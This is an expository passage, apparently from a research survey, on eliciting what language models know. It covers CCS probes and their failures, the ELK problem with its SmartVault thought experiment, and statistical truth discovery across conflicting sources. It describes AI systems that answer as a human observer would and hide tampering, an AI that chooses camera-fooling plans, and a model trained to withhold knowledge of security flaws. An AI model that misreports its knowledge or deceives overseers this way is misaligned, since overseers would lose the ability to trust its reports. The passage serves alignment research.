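Averaged over ten datasets and five of the models Burns and colleagues tested, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly was right 67.2% of the time, and probes fitted with labels 83.7%. For one model, putting wrongly answered questions before the real one cut the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not reduce the accuracy of CCS.

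A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that probes for properties other than truth can also minimize the loss. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Let *h* be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and consider a probe with *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*. The first term of the loss is then [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0. The second is also 0, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is 0. A probe that reports only whether the number of letters is even therefore has the lowest possible loss.

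This is the identifiability problem again, since more questions would not help. However, the proof shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to compute a given property, and even if one can, training may not find it. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and two similar methods tended to pick up whatever stood out most in the activations. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, accuracy at telling good reviews from bad fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes detected the added word perfectly. When they inserted "Alice thinks it's positive" or "Alice thinks it's negative", the probes predicted Alice's opinion, or perhaps just whether her word matched the proposed answer. Probes trained with labels did well throughout.

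Adding more logical conditions would rule out the banana feature, but probably not Alice's opinion. To predict text on the internet, a model needs to represent what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and a coherent person's beliefs pass the same consistency tests as the truth. Burns had suggested that a model would represent few such sets of beliefs, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own, but Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many.

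### Letting the model label its own data

A newer method asks for more than consistency. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels that a pre-trained model finds mutually predictable, meaning that it can guess each label from all the others. They score a set of labels *D* by

*U*(*D*) = α · *P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*)

*P*(*D*) adds up the log probability the model assigns to each label given all the others, *I*(*D*) counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. The search starts with about eight random labels, adds or revises one at a time, repairs any contradictions and usually keeps changes that raise the score. Labels based on counting letters should score badly, because a model given a few examples labelled that way is unlikely to predict the next label.

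On TruthfulQA, training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on these labels gave 90.9% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for training on the correct labels and 63.0% for CCS. Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with preference labels produced this way, and on average it matched one trained with human labels. But when they defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because it can only find concepts the model already associates with the task.

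An unsupervised search for truth may instead find another concept that is more prominent in the model. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, other probes and a method related to Wen and colleagues' that uses less compute, all on harder data. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. On statements by politicians, nearly every method tracked political leaning better than factual correctness, even when prompted for correctness. Most methods also produced about the same confidence on political values as on arithmetic. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair CCS by adjusting groups of similar examples separately, which removes some distracting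 features, but it did not change the overall results in Canavan and colleagues' trials.

They point out that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no correct answers to show that a probe had found politics instead of truth.

### What is true and what sounds true

Most tests use statements whose truth is obvious, so a model that tracks plausibility will pass them. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) separated truth from plausibility. Its prompts showed a model several obvious claims with correct labels, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", labelled false. The model then had to judge common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that had taken the labels to mean "sounds true" would get both kinds wrong.

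They ran this test on successive saved versions of two families of open models, OLMo3 and Apertus, during pre-training. The models switched repeatedly between judging what is true and judging what sounds true, while their scores on ten ordinary datasets stayed stable. The same thing happened in a companion test, where the answers to the example sums ran 1, 2, 3 and the model had to do the next sum instead of continuing the series. On that test, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 went from 81% correct to 0% and back to 81.7% within about 40 billion tokens of training. Larger models were steadier but still switched on harder tasks.

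A wrong answer in the truth test doesn't prove that the model lacks a representation of truth. The examples fit "sounds true" as well as "is true", so the model may represent both and use the wrong one. The same ambiguity affects probes fitted to obvious statements, which may also pick up what sounds true instead of what is true.

### Whether role-playing models believe what they say

A model can change its answer even when it seems sure of a fact. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Misleading context cut its accuracy on them to 33.8%. Its answers were more likely to stay correct when it also reliably answered related questions. The tests measured only the model's answers, so they don't show whether its internal representations changed.

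*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, June 2026) had models play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin, and compared two kinds of false statement. The first kind was widely believed in the character's time, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. The second kind covered the same topics, but the character would have rejected it. The researchers fitted probes to ordinary true and false statements and scaled the probe scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1.

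They also challenged the models. After placing a false claim in the model's own previous turn, they asked whether it was sure, given that many experts disagree, and recorded how often it stood by the claim. A separate test checked whether it would reason from the claim. For Llama 3.3 70B, the results were:

| Training | Rise in probe score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
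| Examples of the character's answers | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrow bad examples, here mostly bad medical advice, becomes broadly more harmful in its behaviour. Its row is only roughly comparable with the others because it uses different statements and because the +0.28 is for falsehoods about historical atrocities, which moved most.

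The first row is good evidence for the second view. A model trained on Darwin's answers imitated him convincingly, yet the probe still scored Darwin's errors well below ordinary truths, and the model usually retracted them when challenged. The other two rows show that training can also change the internal signal, so a probe fitted before such training may become unreliable.

It is less certain that the signal is truth. After the model was trained on the characters' answers, false statements believed in the characters' time scored 0.43, only 0.05 higher than before training. They had already scored well above the average false statement, perhaps because they are plausible or because many people once wrote them down. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. They also fitted the probes to statements whose truth people already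 know, where the truth matches what a well-informed person would say. A probe that had found the model's prediction of what a human observer would conclude, known as a human simulator, could score just as well.

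## Third view: an accurate model may still answer as a human would

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, introduces the human simulator through a thought experiment about a stolen diamond. Christiano, Cotra and Xu agree with the second view that a model which predicts well probably represents a good deal about the world, but they worry that training it on human answers may teach it to report something other than what it represents.

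### The diamond and the camera

A building called the SmartVault guards a diamond with many sensors, locks and other machinery. People can watch the room through a camera, but the controls are too complicated for them, so they build an AI to operate the vault. The AI's main component is a predictor, which takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions that lead to a video they would like.

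People judge only the video. Some sequence of actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing fake, or make the camera show a diamond that is gone. The video would look perfect, so the search might well choose that plan. Extra cameras would help for a while, but a capable enough search might find a plan that fools all of them. Christiano and colleagues would prefer to avoid a world where people keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from its own security system.

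The predictor seems to contain the missing information, since it could hardly predict the picture from a rigged camera unless something in its computation reflected the rigging. If people could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an answer based on that computation, they could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

### Two reporters with the same score

An obvious way to get answers is to give the predictor a second output, the reporter, which takes a question and shares the predictor's computation. Developers would train it on cases where people are sure what happened. They could, for example, let a weak AI run the vault, since its attempts at tampering would be easy to spot. They would hope that the reporter keeps answering honestly when a stronger AI takes over.

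To see how this might fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which ones depend directly on which others. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human's has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

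A direct reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator, converts the first net into the second. It goes through the predictor's points until it finds the diamond and then picks the human value that fits. A human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still there?":

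| What happens | What the camera shows | Human answer | Direct reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it after rigging the camera | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

The training set contains only cases like those in the first two rows. The human simulator matches those labels because people produced them by watching the video, and the direct reporter matches them because people were right in those cases. Neither reporter makes errors on these cases, so more examples of the same kind would not separate them. The reporters disagree only in the last row, which developers leave out of training because nobody can label it reliably.

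Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. Suppose people overlook a theft in 5 of 10,000 training cases. The human simulator copies these mistakes and still gets a perfect score, while the direct reporter is marked wrong for five correct answers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if the evaluator makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, every model that performs optimally gives the evaluator's answers instead of its own best guess. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because they think developers could make them rare and because the problem remains even with perfect labels.

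Better labels would penalize some reporters that answer as a human would, but not all of them. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the result. A reporter that simulated the watchers would lose points. But another bad reporter could avoid the penalty by reasoning with human concepts more thoroughly than any watcher. It could check all hundred software weaknesses that a person might think of, and so catch every trick the operator played, yet still miss an attack that relied on a fact about transistors that no human knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but acquiring such knowledge by training a predictor may take far fewer resources than any process that also explains it to people.

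### Trying to penalise the human simulator

If the answers can't separate the reporters, perhaps the way they compute those answers can. Developers could train the reporter, *r*, to minimise

*L*(*r*) + λ*R*(*r*)

where *L* measures its errors on labelled questions, *R* is a penalty for some suspicious feature and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The two reporters have the same *L*, so training should favour whichever has the smaller *R*. Christiano and colleagues test each candidate penalty in a game. A "builder" proposes it, and a "breaker" looks for a possible world in which a bad reporter would still win.

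The first candidate is a penalty on complexity. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while a direct reporter needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, which sounds shorter. The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. The human model stays the same size, but the dictionary grows and eventually becomes longer than the human model.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell, while people see only how many cells are alive in each large block and think in terms of objects that sit still, drift or collide. To say whether an object is present, the direct reporter must store the exact pattern of cells that makes it up. As objects are made of more cells, that pattern grows in proportion, while the description of how people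 expect objects to behave grows more slowly.

Penalising computation time works better. The predictor has already computed what is going on, so a direct reporter might just look up the answer, while a human simulator has to run the human model's reasoning from scratch. But looking things up could be slow in a predictor with 10 trillion variables if most questions involve many of them, and the time needed to simulate a person would not grow with the predictor's size.

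The builder can reply that some inferences are extremely hard for a simulator, such as working out what an encrypted message says. That doesn't help if the predictor can't read the message either, because then both reporters fail. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether someone could design training questions that are slow to answer by simulation but quick by translation.

Another penalty discourages the reporter from relying on the finished video. If the predictor works through events in order, a direct reporter can answer as soon as the theft happens, but a human simulator has to wait for the camera footage. The counterexample is a careful robber who rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the theft is still uncertain, but it is already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter that answers "safe"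 as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so can therefore answer sooner than a direct one, but it will be wrong whenever the robber steals the diamond.

Developers might also try to stop the reporter from using a model of people. The predictor probably contains one, since people are part of the world it predicts, and the reporter could reuse it instead of learning its own. Blocking the reporter's access to that part of the network would prevent this. However, the reporter could then learn its own model of how people reach conclusions, which might still be simpler than translating a very large predictor.

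Finally, the builder can look for inconsistencies across many cases. Suppose an obscure pattern of memory access helps to corrupt the camera. When a plan includes this pattern, the predictor gives a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault stops the robber, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People don't know what the memory access does, so when they see the diamond, they consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely. The human simulator therefore gives each a 25% chance overall.

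It also almost never reports both at once, because either one is enough to explain the picture. Two unrelated events that each have a 25% chance would coincide about 6% of the time. Overseers could penalise this odd pattern without knowing what happened in any particular case.

The breaker replies that a more sophisticated bad reporter could adjust its answers to hide the pattern. This would require information about where human predictions go wrong, but a model twice the size of the human one might be enough to provide it, and would need little compute compared with a predictor a trillion times larger. Christiano and colleagues call their argument here "very far from watertight", so it weakens this idea but doesn't rule it out.

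### What would count as a solution

A solution must provide a training method that uses about as much computation as ordinary training. The resulting model must run about as fast as the original and do its main job about as well. When asked a question, it must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another.

Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of "know" and rely on examples where it seems obvious what the model knows. To defeat a proposal, the breaker must argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it has the information to do better. A model that predicts the rigged video *because* a thief has swapped the diamond, and then answers that the diamond is still there, meets all three conditions.

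A solution would not have to settle borderline cases, such as whether the diamond would still be the same diamond if someone replaced its atoms one at a time over many years. The model's answers also don't have to explain physics that people have no concepts for. They only have to show people whether the ordinary explanation is true, that the camera shows a diamond because the diamond is there.

Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they find a single convincing counterexample, however unlikely the situation. They insist on this because they fear that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find another. They also think the worst case may be easier to work on, since testing an idea on paper is much faster than running an experiment. In 2021, Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

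### Does the worst case describe real training?

The main objection is that training may never produce the failures these counterexamples describe. Real networks are not tidy Bayes nets. The predictor has already computed what is happening in the scene, so the easiest thing for a reporter to learn may be to report that. Christiano and colleagues found this view common among people optimistic about AI alignment, and themselves thought it plausible that training on easy questions would carry over to hard ones.

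They reply that a real network probably reasons in something like this way about parts of the world, while also using much messier methods. They argue that it would be strange for a training method to work on the messy system but fail on the simple one. They also don't want safety to depend on how a network happens to generalise. This is a good reason to look for a method that doesn't rely on luck, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

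Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem does not give one either. It covers a training method that is indifferent between all models that perform optimally in training. If the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong somewhere else, such a method may produce a model that simulates the evaluator. The optimists argue that real training is not indifferent, so the theorem does not settle their disagreement with ARC. It does show that perfect feedback on answers is not enough by itself, even in a relatively easy setting where the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables and need no dictionary. Friedl and colleagues say the results also apply to systems that are not agents, such as Scientist AI.

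Christiano has since described a broader version of this worry. In *Returning to ARC*, published in August 2026 when he came back as the organisation's executive director, he guessed that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI have a 20–30% chance of breaking down before AI is broadly superhuman. On that estimate, the worst case probably won't happen, but it is likely enough to justify having some people prepare for it.

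### Where the research stands in 2026

Nobody has found a worst-case solution. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest that drew 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions. Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a winning idea had to survive only the counterexamples ARC had already described, so a prize did not mean the idea worked.

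In November 2022, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returned to the diamond example with a new approach, which was to separate predictions by their causes. Usually the model predicts a picture of a diamond because a diamond is there. If it predicts the same picture for an unusual reason, that might be a sign of tampering, and a system that could detect the difference would raise an alarm. By 2024, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* listed most of the 2021 ideas as ones ARC was no longer pursuing.

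The newer idea has also stalled. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture and that it is "mostly on the back burner". ARC now works mainly on a more basic problem, predicting a network's behaviour from its weights instead of running it on samples. One of its best results estimates the average output of a simple type of network more efficiently than sampling does, at least when averaged over random weights. Trained networks have structure that random ones lack, and the account says ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to use that structure.

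Christiano hopes that explanations of this kind will eventually predict when a model would stop telling the truth, for instance because it is honest only when it believes it is in training. He thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is practical. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) studies the problem in existing language models. It proposes training a model with evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it in use to answer for an ideal evaluator. This leaves the original question open, because the model might report either what it has inferred or what an exceptionally careful human would conclude.

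*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) provides a harder test of methods for extracting hidden knowledge. The researchers trained a model to withhold what it knows about security flaws in code. The model resisted every extraction method they tried, although its written reasoning showed evidence that it still knew the answers. But the researchers made this model hide its knowledge on purpose, while a human simulator could arise without anyone intending it, so a method that works on one might fail on the other.

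## Recovering truth and source reliability from conflicting claims

A logbook with one entry a day could not show whether the spring was often dry or the walkers were often wrong. Several entries a day can help, because walkers who are usually right agree with one another more often than walkers who guess. Statisticians have used this idea since the 1970s, and database researchers later took it up under the name truth discovery. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) traces their interest to the conflicts that come from combining noisy sources in databases and on the web. LawZero's plan depends on a similar method working for text, since its network has to infer both what is true and how far to trust each speaker.

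The methods below assume that sources err independently, meaning that once the truth is fixed, a mistake by one source does not change the chance of a mistake by another. Sources that copy each other or share a motive violate this assumption.

### Weighing sources instead of counting them

Suppose source A is right about 90% of yes-or-no claims, while B and C are each right about 60%. A says that a claim is true, and B and C say that it is false. A vote would go against A. But this split has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the claim is true and only 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore

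0.144 / 0.036 = 9 × (2/3)² = 4

A's claim multiplies the odds that A is right by 9, and B's and C's claims each multiply them by 2/3. If the odds start even, they become 4 to 1, so A is right with probability 0.8.

A majority vote among the three would be right 79% of the time, which is worse than trusting A alone. Bayes' rule gives a source with accuracy *p* a weight of log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], which is 2.20 for A and 0.41 for B and C, so it would take six sources like B to outweigh A. A source that guesses has a weight of zero, and one that is usually wrong has a negative weight, so its claims are evidence for the opposite.

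### Working out reliability from agreement

Computing these weights requires the sources' accuracies. We can't measure those without an answer key, but we can infer them from how often the sources agree with each other. We code both the claims and the truth as +1 for "true" and −1 for "false", and let *u* = 2*p* − 1 for a source with accuracy *p*. A perfect source has *u* = 1 and a guesser has *u* = 0. A source's claim multiplied by the truth is +1 when the source is right and −1 when it is wrong, so the average is *p* − (1 − *p*) = *u*.

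When we multiply the claims of two sources, *i* and *j*, about the same item, the truth cancels out because it is a factor in both claims, and (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1. If the errors are independent, the average product is *u*ᵢ*u*ⱼ, and we can calculate that average from the records.

In the example, the average product is 0.16 for A and B, 0.16 for A and C, and 0.04 for B and C. Then

*u*ᴀ² = (0.16 × 0.16) / 0.04 = 0.64

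so *u*ᴀ = 0.8 and A's accuracy is 0.9. Dividing 0.16 by 0.8 gives 0.2 for B and C, or an accuracy of 0.6. Two sources would provide only one product for two unknowns, so this calculation needs at least three.

It also needs a lot of data when sources are weak. The products above mean that A agrees with B 58% of the time, and B agrees with C 52% of the time. Even if all three sources judged the same 10,000 claims, the estimate of A's accuracy would typically be off by about five percentage points. The task is much easier with good sources, since two that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of claims.

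### The mirror solution

The same products also fit *u* = −0.8, −0.2 and −0.2. In this mirror solution, A is wrong 90% of the time, B and C are wrong 60% of the time, and every claim has the opposite truth value. Both solutions fit the records equally well, so this is another failure of identifiability.

Researchers exclude the mirror solution by assumption. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, suggest assuming that most sources do better than chance. In *Spectral Methods meet EM*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), one of the algorithms replaces each estimated accuracy with its mirror image if the estimates average below chance.

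This assumption is usually sensible, and it allows for some very unreliable sources, but it comes from outside the records. A few verified facts could replace it. If someone checks a claim and finds that A was right, that result is nine times more probable under the ordinary solution than under the mirror one. LawZero's stock of measurements and proofs might serve this purpose, provided that a source's accuracy on checkable claims is evidence of its accuracy on other claims.

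### Dawid and Skene's method

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often clinicians make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the true answer. Their model gives each source a confusion matrix, a table with the probability of each answer for each true category. A source can therefore be good at recognising true claims and bad at recognising false ones. They estimated these tables with a procedure called expectation-maximization (EM), which works as follows:

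1. Guess the answer to every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and count how often each source gave each answer in each category.
3. Use these counts and Bayes' rule to calculate a new probability for every possible answer to every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now counting each item in proportion to its probabilities, until the numbers settle.

For sources A, B and C, with unlimited data, even prior odds and a single accuracy per source, the procedure gives:

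| Round | A's estimated accuracy | B's and C's estimated accuracy | Probability that A is right when B and C disagree with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Final | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The first round overestimates the accuracy of B and C because they often form the majority that is used as the standard. By the sixth round, the procedure has begun to favor A, but it needs hundreds more rounds to get close to the correct accuracies. Dawid and Skene described EM as "slow but sure".

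EM can stop at the wrong answer. Each round makes the observed claims more probable under the model, but the process can end at a local peak, and which peak it reaches can depend on the starting guess. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) notes that Dawid and Skene admitted they did not know how accurate their estimates were. Theoretical guarantees came more than thirty years after their work. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proved how quickly a modified version of EM converges. Zhang and colleagues then showed that a single round of EM can be enough if it starts from reliability estimates based on agreement, under conditions discussed below.

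In *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) refitted the model to data from the 1979 paper, in which five anaesthetists graded the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. Their Bayesian version assigned a grade with near certainty to 40 patients. Using only the best-fitting set of parameters gave probabilities closer to 0 and 1, which Pullin and colleagues consider overconfident. They also fitted the model to five dentists' readings of X-rays. Four were very accurate on healthy teeth and less accurate on decayed ones, while the fifth was better at recognising decay.

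Neither dataset has an answer key, so the results look plausible but nobody can check them. Zhang and colleagues provide a better test, using five sets of online workers' answers for which they knew the truth:

| Task | Average answers per item | Error of majority vote | Error of Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify bird species | 39 | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Judge whether one text implies another | 10 | 10.3% | 7.1% |
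| Assess documents | 4.6 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Identify dog breeds | 9.1 | 19.6% | 16.7% |
| Rate search results | 5.8 | 26.9% | 15.7% |

In these runs, EM started from a majority vote. Starting it from agreement-based estimates instead changed the error by at most about one percentage point. Weighting the workers helped on every task, but it still got 30% of the documents wrong.

### TruthFinder

Crowd workers answer the questions that researchers give them, whereas websites publish whatever they like. In 2007, Yin, Han and Yu introduced TruthFinder to deal with conflicts between websites. It starts by giving every site the same trustworthiness, *t*. It then calculates its confidence in each claim as the probability that at least one of the sites making it is right:

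confidence = 1 − (1 − *t*₁)(1 − *t*₂)(1 − *t*₃)…

Next, it sets each site's trustworthiness to the average confidence of its claims, and repeats both steps until the values settle. The full method also lets similar answers raise one another's confidence.

If sources A, B and C have trustworthiness values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, A's claim has a confidence of 0.9, and the opposite claim, from B and C, has a confidence of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. TruthFinder therefore picks A's claim, as Bayes' rule does. But if another source like B supported the opposite claim, its confidence would rise to 0.936 and TruthFinder would pick it instead, although Bayes' rule would still favour A's claim by 2.7 to 1. The confidences of the two contradictory claims also add up to more than 1, because the formula ignores the sources that dispute a claim. This does less harm if only one answer can be right and the program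 picks the highest-scoring one. It is a serious problem when several answers can be right, as when a book has more than one author.

### The Latent Truth Model

Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration*, designed their Latent Truth Model for questions with several right answers. It separates two kinds of error, asserting something false and leaving out something true. Their example is the cast of a Harry Potter film:

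| Actor | IMDb | Netflix | BadSource.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Radcliffe | Lists | Lists | Lists |
| Emma Watson | Lists | Omits | Lists |
| Rupert Grint | Lists | Omits | Omits |
| Johnny Depp | Omits | Omits | Lists |

Grint was in the film and Depp was not, but only one of the three sites lists Grint and only one lists Depp, so voting can't tell the true claim from the false one. The model can, because it also uses omissions as evidence. When a site lists some of the cast but leaves out Grint, the model counts the omission as a denial that may be mistaken. It ignores omissions by sites that don't cover the film.

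Suppose that IMDb lists 90% of the real cast members and 5% of the false ones, Netflix lists 35% and 2%, and BadSource.com lists 65% and 50%. (These figures are invented.) The likelihood ratios are then

Grint: (0.90/0.05) × (0.65/0.98) × (0.35/0.50) ≈ 8.4

Depp: (0.10/0.95) × (0.65/0.98) × (0.65/0.50) ≈ 0.09

With even prior odds, the probability is 89% for Grint and 8% for Depp. Netflix's omission of Grint is only weak evidence against him, because Netflix leaves out most actors anyway.

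The model estimates these rates and the truth together using Gibbs sampling, which replaces EM's step-by-step improvement with repeated random draws. It first labels every possible fact true or false at random. For each source, it then counts the assertions and omissions among facts labeled true and among facts labeled false. It goes through the facts one at a time, removes each from the counts, uses the remaining counts to calculate the probability that the fact is true, and draws a new label with that probability. Finally, it averages each fact's labels over many passes, ignoring the early ones; 50 passes were enough on film data.

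Zhao and colleagues tested the model on authors listed by 879 online booksellers and on film directors listed by 12 sources, and hand-labelled 100 books and 100 films to check the answers. They kept only the films on which the sources conflicted. They compared the model with several others, including 3-Estimates, which considers omissions but gives each source a single accuracy:

| Method | Accuracy on books | Accuracy on films | Share of false film facts accepted |
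|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Truth Model | 99.5% | 89.2% | 15.0% |
| 3-Estimates | 88.0% | 85.2% | 13.3% |
| Voting | 88.0% | 82.1% | 41.7% |
| TruthFinder | 88.0% | 73.1% | 100% |

TruthFinder accepted every claim in both tests, so its accuracy equals the share of claims that were true. Its inventors had used the same book data, but they treated each seller's whole list of authors as a single answer, which suits the method better. Voting failed on books because many sellers name only the first author, so co-authors fell short of half the votes. With a threshold of about 20% instead of 50%, voting would have done about as well as the Latent Truth Model on books, but nobody would have known to lower the threshold without an answer key.

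The labelled samples are also small. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017), a comparison of twelve truth-discovery methods, uses artificial data to show that sparse answer keys can bias such comparisons. The ranking on films is less certain than the ranking on books, where the gap is large.

The model's results also depend on a strong assumption that sources rarely assert false facts. Zhao and colleagues gave the model this prior because otherwise it "could flip every truth", which is the mirror solution again. For films, the prior carried as much weight as watching each source respond to 10,100 false facts and assert only 100 of them. The average source made about 9,000 claims in the whole dataset, so the assumption counted at least as much as the evidence. In tests on artificial data, accuracy stayed near 100% until source quality fell below about 0.6, and it dropped to about 50% when sources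 correctly rejected only 30% of false facts.

### When the records determine the answer

Multiplying raw claims works if each source has a single accuracy. It can mislead when sources treat true and false claims differently, because two sources that say "true" to everything agree every time without knowing anything. Parisi and colleagues therefore subtract each source's average answer before multiplying. The result is the covariance, which for sources *i* and *j* is

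*q*ᵢⱼ = (1 − *b*²)(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)

Here π is a source's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on true claims and its accuracy on false ones, and *b* is the share of claims that are true minus the share that are false. In this formula, one number per source determines every covariance between different sources. A standard matrix calculation recovers these numbers up to a common scale and sign. Once an assumption fixes the sign, the numbers are enough to rank the sources from best to worst.

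The factor 1 − *b*² matters for ordinary text. It equals 1 when half the claims are true, but only about 0.04 when 99% are. If nearly everything in a collection is true, there are few errors to learn from, and chance variation can easily hide which sources make them.

With four or more sources, the table has more entries than the formula has unknowns, so researchers can partly test whether errors are independent. Parisi and colleagues applied their method to the predictions of 33 machine-learning programs on 17 datasets. One pattern accounted for more than 80% of the variation in the estimated table when errors were nearly independent, but only about half on datasets where many programs barely beat chance. On a few other datasets, many programs made identical mistakes. On every dataset, starting EM from the new estimates still gave a median accuracy at least as high as starting from a majority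 vote.

Zhang and colleagues give conditions for recovering the right answers that also cover questions with more than two possible answers. The sources must divide into three groups whose errors are independent. Within each group, the average answers must distinguish all the categories, and the right answer must on average be more common than any single wrong one. Every category and every source must appear in the data, and for each pair of categories, some sources must be able to tell the two apart. If these conditions hold and there are enough sources and questions, their method recovers the right answer to every question with high probability.

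The proof can require a very large number of items. In the simple case with one accuracy per source, this number depends on how far the third-best source is from guessing. If that source's accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.6, its margin over guessing falls from 0.4 to 0.1, and the relevant term in the requirement grows 4⁶ = 4,096 times. This dependence explains why one excellent source surrounded by near-guessers is a hard case. The required number is sufficient but not necessary, so real data may need far fewer items.

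### Panels of language models

Developers often ask several language models to grade a piece of writing and then combine the verdicts. The same statistics suit this task because the models differ in reliability and human grades are expensive. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits Dawid–Skene to yes-or-no verdicts and flags the ones the fitted model is uncertain about. To deal with the mirror solution, it chooses the version that agrees better with the majority vote.

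*AGORA* (2026) uses graded scores and evidence about one quality, such as clarity, to help estimate others. Dawid–Skene needs several times as many items to reach the same accuracy. In tests with 100 randomly chosen panels on three benchmarks, AGORA's combined scores matched human rankings better than those of other standard methods.

The statistics find a hidden variable that explains why the judges agree, but that variable may not be quality. If every judge prefers long answers, their agreement will make them all look reliable. *AGORA* acknowledges that its scores inherit any bias that all the judges share. *Who can we trust?* (2026), which estimates the reliability of models that compare texts, warns that shared biases can remain even when agreement improves. A close match with human ratings wouldn't rule out a bias that the human raters also share.

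### From tables of claims to ordinary text

The successful tests used convenient data, since the researchers knew which claims concerned the same question and most questions had several sources. Ba, Berti-Equille and colleagues found that no single truth-discovery method suits every case on the open web. They describe crises as a hard case because very few observers can report what is happening at first.

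Many claims on the web have only one or two independent sources, which limits how much data about other claims can help. If the only evidence for a claim is one source that is right 60% of the time, and the prior odds are even, the claim has only a 60% probability of being true, even when the source's accuracy is known exactly. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that when sources are too few or too uninformative, every method must get a fixed share of items wrong in the worst case, even if it is given each source's reliability.

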